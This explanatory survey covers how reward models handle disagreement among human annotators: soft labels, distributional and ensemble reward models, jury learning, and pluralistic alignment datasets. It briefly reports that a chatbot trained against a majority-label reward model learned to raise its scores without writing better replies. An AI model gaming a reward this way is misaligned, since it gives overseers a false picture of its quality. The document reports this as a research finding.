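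It might be good that a single-score reward model doesn't give extreme preferences more weight. As Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, giving them more weight would help the low-income students, but catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income or the question they were answering. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons record which reply was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. The researchers trained one model on the helpfulness labels, another on the harmlessness labels and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a harmful reply out of a chatbot. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher than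 the safe one for 25 percent of the prompts, compared with 52 percent for the helpfulness model and 4 percent for the harmlessness model. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it couldn't simply replace the combined model. But the combined model's score doesn't show which of the two questions produced it.

### An incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. Suppose the 51 people who rank the replies about running A, B, C realise that B will win. They could claim to prefer the clumsy reply C to B. B's Borda count would then fall from 74.5 percent to 49 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent, so A would win with 51 percent.

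Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a vulnerability of systems trained on human feedback. They infer it from known results about voting and did not test whether annotators behave this way. In the example, at least 48 of the 51 would have to lie for A to win outright, and they would need to know roughly how everyone else would vote. Paid annotators may have little reason to care which reply wins. The risk seems greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, since they will use the resulting chatbot and an organised group could coordinate its ratings.

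### Divided preferences in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual judgments behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the replies in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out each annotator's preference from the difference between the two scores.

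They counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives similar figures for MultiPref, with annotators on opposite sides in 46 percent of pairs and polarised in 11 percent.

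These figures are consistent with the theory that disagreement is noise. If four annotators each had an independent 88 percent chance of choosing the better reply, they would split on 40 percent of the pairs. The reasons for the splits are therefore more informative than their number. Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a split can have several causes.

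| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
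| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or made-up content in a reply | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace would make a better gift. One reply had 356 words and the other had 53. Careful annotators could easily prefer different replies, and adding more annotators wouldn't reveal the correct length.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The examples make this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and replies without asking the annotators. If an annotator clicked carelessly on a pair of replies with very different lengths, the result could look like a disagreement about length. The last row of the table concerns errors in the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes. When three of the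 researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed.

If a prompt has two interpretations, the chatbot could ask the user which one they meant. If people want responses of different lengths, clearer instructions could get annotators to agree on a house style, but users' preferences would still differ.

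### Scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models score divided pairs differently from agreed ones. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024, on either the majority labels or all the labels, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models trained on all the labels favoured one reply almost as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, although in theory they should have given divided pairs a smaller gap between the two replies' scores.

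They also checked whether a small gap could identify the most divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Bradley-Terry model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Trained on all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |

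All four results are slightly below chance. Training on all the labels did make the MultiPref model less decisive overall. On pairs where people agreed, the average probability it gave to its preferred reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The model had become more cautious about everything without learning which pairs would divide people. (Reward models that output a range of scores did better on this test.)

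This qualifies the calculation with 80 and 20 people. A score gap of ln 4 fits that pair best if the model can treat the pair separately. A real model has to use the text of two unfamiliar replies to predict how many people will dissent, and training data with only a few labels per pair may provide little information about this.

Larger reward models may have similar difficulties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong open reward model at the time, gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Language models that compare replies directly can also be too decisive. When Zhang and colleagues asked one to judge MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner 73.8 percent of the time when people were divided and 73.1 percent of the time when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less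 often when people were divided (57.3 percent) than when they agreed (64.6 percent).

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related weakness in a larger model. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human preference ratings across 500 items, but only 0.11 on the 65 percent of items with the most disagreement. Any model would probably show some of this drop, since average ratings are less reliable when people disagree and tend to vary less once the clearest cases are excluded.

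In 2026, Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels, using newer but smaller Llama models. Soft labels gave smaller score gaps, as expected from the theory. With MultiPref as training data, majority labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels on RewardBench, a test of reward models (75.9 versus 71.7 percent), but lower accuracy on another test, PPE-P (57.1 versus 59.3 percent). On PPE-P, majority labels also made the model overconfident. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, was 0.236 with soft labels but 0.295 with majority labels, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50 percent.

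Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot. With majority labels, the quality of its replies soon began to fall, as the chatbot learned to get high scores without writing better replies. With soft labels, quality did not fall as quickly. But they measured quality with another single-score reward model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people with minority preferences were better served. They also didn't compare the score gaps on agreed and divided pairs, so we still don't know whether newer reward models would do better on Zhang and colleagues' test.

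## Models that represent disagreement

A model can output a spread of opinion for each item, a prediction for each annotator, or several scores from reward functions with different preferences, instead of one score or label per item. Split votes are enough to train a model of the spread or a set of reward functions, but predicting each annotator's judgments requires data that records who made each one.

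### A share for each item

The simplest such model is an ordinary classifier trained on soft labels. With the 60/40 split on the running reply, training moves p, the predicted probability of "yes", towards 0.6. Classifiers usually compute p from an unbounded number called a logit, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is p − 0.6. The slope is 0.3 at p = 0.9, so training lowers p, and −0.1 at p = 0.5, so training raises it. If the developer had stored only the majority's "yes", the slope would be p − 1, which is −0.1 at p = 0.9, so training would make the same model more confident instead of less.

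A share based on a few annotators is a rough target. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would say "yes", a random panel of four would be unanimous about 16 percent of the time, and no panel of four could record a 60/40 split. These errors average out over many similar items, but only if the model can detect the similarity from the text.

Soft labels seem to reduce overconfidence. Using HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, Fang and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on soft labels was slightly more accurate than one trained on majority labels (79.4 versus 77.7 percent on RewardBench, and 60.9 versus 60.3 percent on PPE-P). Its Brier score on PPE-P was also better, at 0.267 versus 0.285, but always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25, so even the soft-label model was overconfident. Soft labels also don't record which annotators agreed with each other, as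 the example with P, Q, R and S showed.

### A mean and a variance for each reply

A Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided vote only by moving two scores closer together. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a normal distribution, so the model outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each reply. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

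P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the formula predicts that 99 percent of people prefer A. If A's standard deviation is 2, perhaps because people disagree about its advice to go running, the prediction falls to 69 percent. Training uses ordinary comparisons and adjusts both outputs to make the observed choices more probable. Another version, the categorical model, replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate clusters of opinion.

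Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the Anthropic dataset that combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the normal version, the figure was 0.89 when they trained it on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both. The model therefore detected that something missing from the text affected the labels, without any information that annotators had answered two different questions.

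The developer still has to decide how to use the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested scoring each reply by a low percentile of its distribution. At the 1st percentile, for example, a reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, while a reply with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.27, so the second reply ranks higher despite its lower mean. This rule should penalise a jailbroken reply that is very good by one standard and very bad by another.

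| Model trained on both sets of labels | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

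Both distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks when scored by their means. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which the developer could apply only because the models had recorded a spread. Compared with the standard model, the categorical version with this rule nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. However, the disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect differences between people's values.

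Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional reward model on all the annotators' preferences and tested how well it distinguished pairs of replies that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. The Bradley-Terry models had scored slightly below chance, so a gain of 0.16 over them would mean a score of about 0.60 to 0.65. The distributional model would then still get more than a third of comparisons between a divided pair and an agreed one wrong.

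A detector like this could be useful even if nobody trained a chatbot with it. Zhang and colleagues used their method to search an existing benchmark for prompts on which people would probably disagree. They found cases where AI judges had unduly penalised chatbots for refusing an unsafe request or asking what the user meant.

### Why comparisons may not reveal the spread

Comparisons show which reply people prefer, but they may not show which reply people disagree about. In the Pell Grant example, the customers' underlying scores could take either of these forms:

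| | Score for leaving the grant out | Score for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 for everyone | −1 for 80 percent, +20 for 20 percent |
| Case 2 | +1 for 80 percent, −20 for 20 percent | 0 for everyone |

Each person's gain or loss from mentioning the grant is the same in both cases, so everyone would make the same choice between the two replies. But the spread is in the scores for the reply that mentions the grant in case 1 and for the reply that omits it in case 2. A developer who scored replies by their 1st percentile would omit the grant in case 1, where mentioning it scores −1, and mention it in case 2, where omitting it scores −20. The cautious rule that worked against jailbreaks could therefore help or harm the low-income students, depending on which reply has the spread, and the developer can't learn that from the students' choices between these replies.

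Comparisons with other replies would supply more information, but Fang and colleagues proved that some ambiguity remains in the normal version however many comparisons the developer collects. Adding the same amount to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 92 percent of people prefer the first reply, and so do means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. A standard deviation of 10 therefore means little on its own.

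This proof doesn't rule out using the model to rank replies by how divisive they are, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But the formula also assumes that a person's opinion of one reply is independent of their opinion of the other. If half the annotators would score both replies 2 points lower than the others do, each reply's scores are widely spread, yet everyone may still prefer A. The comparisons would then be unanimous, and the model would infer a narrow spread.

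Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity about scale by adding two "anchors", or fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for an acceptable reply and 2 for a good one. If 84 percent of people consider a reply at least acceptable and 16 percent consider it good, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures for another reply are 69 and 31 percent, the thresholds lie half a standard deviation from the mean, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two replies are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

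Without anchors, the normal version performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its estimated means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened this correlation. The anchors also raised accuracy on RewardBench, although the results on PPE-P were less consistent.

| Reward model trained on MultiPref | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
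| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean and variance, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The gain on RewardBench may have little to do with disagreement. The anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the anchored models had more information about quality than the other models in the comparison. When the labels come from one AI judge, the standard deviation may also reflect how hard it is to predict that judge's verdict from the text, rather than how much people disagree. The anchors would tie it to human disagreement if many people had said whether each reply was acceptable.

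### A prediction for each annotator

A model can also predict how a particular annotator, such as A3 or A9, would label a reply. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) proposed a network for this with a shared part and a separate output for each annotator. The shared part is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and each annotator's output converts this list into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training on a label from A3 adjusts the shared part and A3's output but not A9's. The network can therefore learn about language from everyone's labels while learning A3's attitude to risk from A3's labels.

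Some other methods come from recommender systems, which use the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict whether someone will like a film. If A3 and A9 have agreed on most replies so far, A9's "no" to a new reply is evidence that A3 would say "no" too. Unlike a soft label, these predictions can distinguish two stable groups from annotators who split differently on each reply.

Neither approach can say much about a person who has never labelled anything. This matters for chatbots, because most users are not annotators.

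The reply in the running example shows why the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition scored predictions of soft labels separately from predictions of individual annotators. Suppose one system predicts that six annotators, including A3, A5, A7 and A9, would say "yes" and the other four would say "no", while another system predicts "yes" for all ten.

| System's prediction | Distance from the soft label | Share of annotators predicted wrongly |
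|---|---|---|
| Six "yes" and four "no", with all four dissenters wrongly predicted to say "yes" | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Yes" for all ten | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first system gets the proportions exactly right but is wrong about eight of the ten people, while the second misses the disagreement entirely but is wrong about only four. A developer who wants to know how divided people are would prefer the first system, but it would be of little use for giving A9 the kind of advice A9 wants.

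Developers can also combine predictions of individual annotators' labels into a single decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the developer chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury and the model predicts how each juror would label the item. The predicted labels determine the output. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another would call the reply in the running example too cautious. If two-thirds of the annotators come from the first group, 60 percent of all annotators will call it too cautious. A jury with equal numbers from each group would split 50–50, and a jury with two-thirds from the second group would vote 60 to 40 that the reply is not too cautious.

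Jury learning requires the developer to state whose opinions count and by how much, whereas with a majority vote this depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. The developer must still decide which jury to choose. The method also depends on accurate predictions for each juror. Giving a minority group six seats on a jury is not much use if the model wrongly predicts that those six jurors will label like everyone else. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gordon and colleagues showed that groups with too little representation in the training data get biased results, and that giving their labels more weight may correct this.

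Personalised reward models apply the same idea to a chatbot's users. Such a model takes the prompt, the reply and some information about the user, often a list of numbers inferred from the user's earlier choices. It can then give the same reply about running a high score for a user who dislikes caution and a low score for one who wants it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods sometimes need strong assumptions about how to summarise a user, and may create echo chambers.

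Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work tested methods for serving people with different preferences mainly on synthetic datasets, in which researchers chose which features people would disagree about and how often. A model can do well on such data by discovering the researchers' rule, but real annotators may be less consistent, and their reasons may not appear in the data.

### Which annotators the models predict well

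Lowmanstone and colleagues ran a much broader test on real annotators' labels, with 15 algorithms and 46 English datasets. The algorithms included versions of the network by Davani and colleagues, recommender-style methods and simple averages. The datasets mostly concerned offensive language, emotions, sentiment and social norms. The researchers trained the algorithms on about 95 percent of each dataset's labels and tested them on the rest.

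Lowmanstone and colleagues gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who labelled the same text differently. In the running example, six of the other nine annotators disagreed with A3 about the reply, so A3's score for that item would be 0.67. A1 would score 0.44, because four of the other nine disagreed. They then checked whether the algorithms made larger errors on annotators with higher scores.

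For each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement score exceeded the dataset average, the normalised squared error rose by 0.025 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For an algorithm that outputs only "yes" or "no", that means 2.5 more mistakes in every 100 predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, it adds 250 to the squared error. If the typical error was 20 points for an average annotator, it would be about 25 points for an annotator whose score was one standard deviation above average.

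Lowmanstone and colleagues expected the algorithms to make worse predictions for annotators who had labelled fewer texts, but found no significant difference. They suggest that people concerned about privacy could probably withhold labels without getting much worse predictions, but they acknowledge that the study is correlational and didn't test what happens when someone removes data.

The larger errors on dissenters have at least two possible explanations. The algorithms may fall back on the average opinion, which is a good prediction for people who usually agree with it. But some annotators have high disagreement scores because they answer carelessly, and no algorithm can reliably predict random answers. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish these annotators from someone like A9, who has a settled preference for caution. If A9 always disagreed with the majority in the same circumstances,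 a model with enough of A9's labels could in principle predict them perfectly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking annotators to label some texts twice and comparing the errors on consistent dissenters with those on inconsistent ones.

Extra labels should matter most for annotators whose views differ from the average, since the average already predicts the others fairly well. Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated a single effect of the amount of data for all annotators together, so their result could hide a benefit for dissenters among the larger number of people for whom extra labels made little difference.

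One study advises dataset creators who want high performance to write guidelines that increase agreement. This makes sense if annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear, but if they disagree because they have different standards, the advice would improve scores by removing the disagreement that the models are supposed to represent. Even with the disagreement left in, the more elaborate algorithms were not always worth the added complexity. Most families of algorithms did better than simple averages overall, but on some datasets the best prediction of an annotator's rating was the average of other people's ratings of the same text.

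### A small set of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues represent conflicting preferences without recording who holds them. They train an ensemble, a small group of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies to a prompt, the total weight of the functions that score one reply above the other equals the share of people who prefer that reply.

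In the earlier example, 80 of 100 people preferred reply A, which says a gentle run is fine, to reply B, which recommends rest. The calibration error is the squared difference between the ensemble's share for reply A and the people's share.

| Ensemble | Weight of functions that prefer A | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One function, which prefers A | 100% | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
| Two functions with equal weight, one for each reply | 50% | (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09 |
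| Five functions with equal weight, four of which prefer A | 80% | 0 |
| Two functions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the heavier of which prefers A | 80% | 0 |

A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict 80 percent for this pair. An ensemble's advantage is clearer with the three replies that 51 people ranked A, B, C and 49 ranked B, C, A. The best Bradley-Terry scores mispredicted the vote split for every pair, but two reward functions, one for each ranking, reproduce all three splits exactly with weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

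The developer can then train a separate chatbot with each function and choose between the chatbots' answers at random, according to the weights. When there is only one score, a low penalty for moving away from the starting model magnifies the majority's preference. Here, a low penalty makes each chatbot more decisive but doesn't change how often the developer uses that chatbot. The developer could also let users choose a chatbot, or show them several answers.

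Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, can always achieve an average error of at most ε, so it doesn't need one function per annotator. The proof relies on sampling. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected error on an 80/20 pair would be 0.8 × 0.2 / k. With five people this is 0.032, less than the 0.04 of a single function. For an average error of 0.01, 25 people would be enough even if every pair split 50–50.

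Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, though, even when the developer knows the exact vote on every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method:

1. Train one reward model on the soft labels.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction for each pair from the actual share of votes.
3. Train another reward model to predict these remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
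4. Recalculate all the weights, then repeat from step 2.

One study tested ensembles of up to eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Three contained human judgments, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from ten models in place of people. On every dataset, two to four reward models together had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve, even one that matched the majority's choice on every test pair. The gains levelled off at around six models.

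This benchmark is less demanding than it may seem. The imaginary single function always gives one reply 100 percent, so its error is large when people are divided. In MultiPref, the average majority was only 63 percent, so such a function would have an average error of at least 0.37², or 0.137. Two reward functions with exactly opposite preferences and equal weights would always predict 50–50. Their average error would be at most 0.065, so they would easily beat the benchmark without having learned anything about the replies.

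The result on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, is more informative. The average majority there was 84 percent, so always predicting 50–50 would have failed. But on all four datasets, a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts probabilities would be a fairer baseline than a function that can only output 0 or 100 percent.

The reward functions also don't necessarily correspond to groups of people. Halpern and colleagues stress that many different mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes, so no method can recover the true mixture from the shares alone. Nor do the shares for each pair determine how many people favour each of several replies. Suppose half of the population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50–50,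 but B is the favourite of a third of the population. An ensemble calibrated on pairs could therefore contain no function that puts B first, even if a third of users would choose it.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing too much calibration. They intend this to guard against functions that reward behaviour most annotators would strongly reject, such as helping with fraud. But the measure counts only how often a function disagrees, so a function that represents a small minority's reasonable preference could also look like an outlier. The developer would have to check what the function rewards before deciding whether to remove it.

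### Whether dissenters gain the most

Perspectivists expect these models to help most with annotators who often disagree with the majority, whom a single label represents worst. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the algorithms predict these annotators less accurately, which is compatible with that expectation. Suppose A9 disagrees with the majority on 40 of 100 replies and A1 on 5. A model that always predicts the majority's answer makes 40 errors on A9 and 5 on A1. If a network with separate outputs makes 25 errors on A9 and still makes 5 on A1, all of the improvement is on A9, even though the network predicts A1 much better.

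To find out who gains, researchers would need to compare how quickly errors rise with disagreement for each kind of algorithm. If errors rise more slowly for the networks with separate outputs than for a simple average of other people's ratings, dissenters have gained the most. Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated one rate for all the algorithms together. Leaving out the simple averages changed this rate little, so the other algorithms still did worse on dissenters. But the simple averages were only one of six families, so even a sizeable difference between them and the rest might not have changed the overall rate much.

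The experiments with reward models provide even less evidence about individual dissenters. The AUROC reported by Zhang and colleagues measures how well a model finds the pairs people disagree on, and the calibration error measures how well an ensemble predicts the proportions. A model could do well on both and still be wrong about what a particular dissenter wants, like the system in the competition example that predicted six "yes" and four "no" but was wrong about eight of the ten people. Researchers could test this more directly by using named judgments to identify the annotators who most often lose the vote, then asking them whether they prefer the new chatbot's replies to those of a chatbot trained on a single score.

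## Pluralistic alignment and the choice of one policy

A developer who can predict how people will disagree about a reply still has to decide how the chatbot should handle that disagreement. Pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI that serves people with different values and preferences, doesn't settle that decision. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of the aim, and a chatbot can achieve one while failing at the others.

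### Three aims on one question

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether a father who can no longer live alone should move in with his grown-up children. In their country, 55 percent of adults think he should, 30 percent favour a care home and 15 percent think he should decide.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain all three answers. The name comes from the Overton window, which in politics is the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They don't say how large a significant swath must be. The chatbot would mention the father's wishes if the threshold were 10 percent, but not if it were 20 percent.

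A steerably pluralistic chatbot would answer from a viewpoint that someone has chosen. A user might explain that their family expects children to look after their parents, and the chatbot would reason from that expectation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation as a case of this, because the viewpoint is the user's own.

A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would give each answer as often as the population does. If 1,000 people asked, about 550 would hear that the father should move in, 300 that he should go into a care home and 150 that he should decide. This is an odd way to advise anyone, since the advice each person gets depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind models that stand in for a population, for example to test a survey before real respondents take it.

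### The labels each aim needs

To present the range of reasonable answers, a developer needs answers that people have checked. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and polling people again on whether each one is reasonable. The second poll must let people accept several answers, as Chua and colleagues' raters could. Only 15 percent of adults put the father's wishes first, but 90 percent might accept that answer as reasonable.

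For a chatbot to adopt a requested viewpoint, its developer needs many judgments from the same people, linked by a code or a description of each person. A new question may not resemble any that annotators have judged, so the chatbot has to infer from their other answers how someone with that viewpoint would respond. Soft labels don't allow this because they don't record who gave each answer.

To match a population, the developer needs shares from a representative sample, because a soft label shifts with the make-up of the annotator pool.

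| Aim | What the majority label provides | What the soft label provides |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range | One of the three answers | People's first choices, but not which other answers they would accept |
| Adopt a viewpoint | The commonest answer, whoever asks | No link between one person's answers to different questions |
| Match a population | 100 percent for an answer that 55 percent favour | The right shares, if the sample is representative |

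A soft label could supply candidate answers for the first aim. But if only a small share of annotators chose an answer, they may have chosen it by mistake, and the developer would still need to ask people whether each answer is acceptable.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. At the start of a conversation, participants rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 ratings.

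The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful replies are important, rating these qualities 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on the importance of value alignment, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Identity somewhat influenced the topics people raised, but people from a variety of backgrounds raised each topic.

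*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset from a team mostly at Meta. The team hired annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four replies. The annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in writing.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
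| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| People in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

Both datasets link each person's judgments, so both suit the steerable aim. PRISM can't supply shares for a particular prompt, because only one person judged the replies to it. Community Alignment can, but a share of 60 percent based on ten annotators has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even Community Alignment's balanced subsets are not random samples of a country. Neither dataset's annotators were asked directly which replies are acceptable. PRISM's slider comes closest, but a developer would have to choose the score at which a reply becomes acceptable.

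Annotators can only choose among the replies they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. If the model never offers spiritual comfort, no one can learn from the data that some people would prefer it. To find out how common this problem is, the researchers had YouGov survey nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among a Llama model's default reply and three others selected to differ in values. The main comparison used two dimensions from research on global values: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus survival (putting economic and physical security first). The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41 percent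 of people's preference scores.

This figure may exaggerate the mismatch. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, so a score on one dimension averages about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three selected replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone would scatter some people across every combination of values. The main analysis also excludes choices of the default reply, although people who chose it may have been content with what chatbots usually write.

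The evidence about the models doesn't depend on these scores. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time and survival values 30 percent, averaged across models. When they asked a model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. They used this second method to generate replies for Community Alignment.

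Some laboratories have asked the public for more than ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a 2022 project in which DeepMind trained a model to write consensus statements, and users preferred these to any statement written by an individual. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, researchers used public input to choose the principles that guide a model's training. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the problem of aggregation from ratings to principles, because public input must still be combined into a single list.

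### What individual labels added

The most direct test of the steerable aim so far used PRISM's own participants. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited them back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- a Llama model with no further training;
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences together;
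- a version that also learned a representation of each participant from that person's own ratings;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions.

Participants preferred both models with further training to the other two, but the version with individual representations did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's preferences together.

This doesn't show that people want the same thing from a chatbot. The median participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, and some people's tastes may have changed in two years. The shared model could also serve people differently without being given their identities because, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out, people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. Still, the result suggests that linked labels may bring little benefit when each person supplies only a few.

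The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did, but they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than was possible given how consistent people were in their own judgments. Simulated annotators are therefore a poor substitute for the people whose viewpoints a chatbot is supposed to adopt.

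### Whether training narrows the range of answers

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that the usual training from human preferences makes a model's answers less varied than the public's. They compared models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions from surveys and a personality test. For Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the distance between its answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance rose in almost every comparison, though by only 0.02 for GPT-3 on the same questions, and GPT-3 moved closer to people on the personality test.

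Work from 2026 leaves the hypothesis plausible but doesn't settle it. Halpern and colleagues say that strong optimisation for a reward can cause narrowing. In the Community Alignment paper, revised in February 2026, Zhang, Milli and colleagues report results for 21 models that fit this account. But they tested only finished models, not earlier versions, so the narrow range could also come from the models' original training text.

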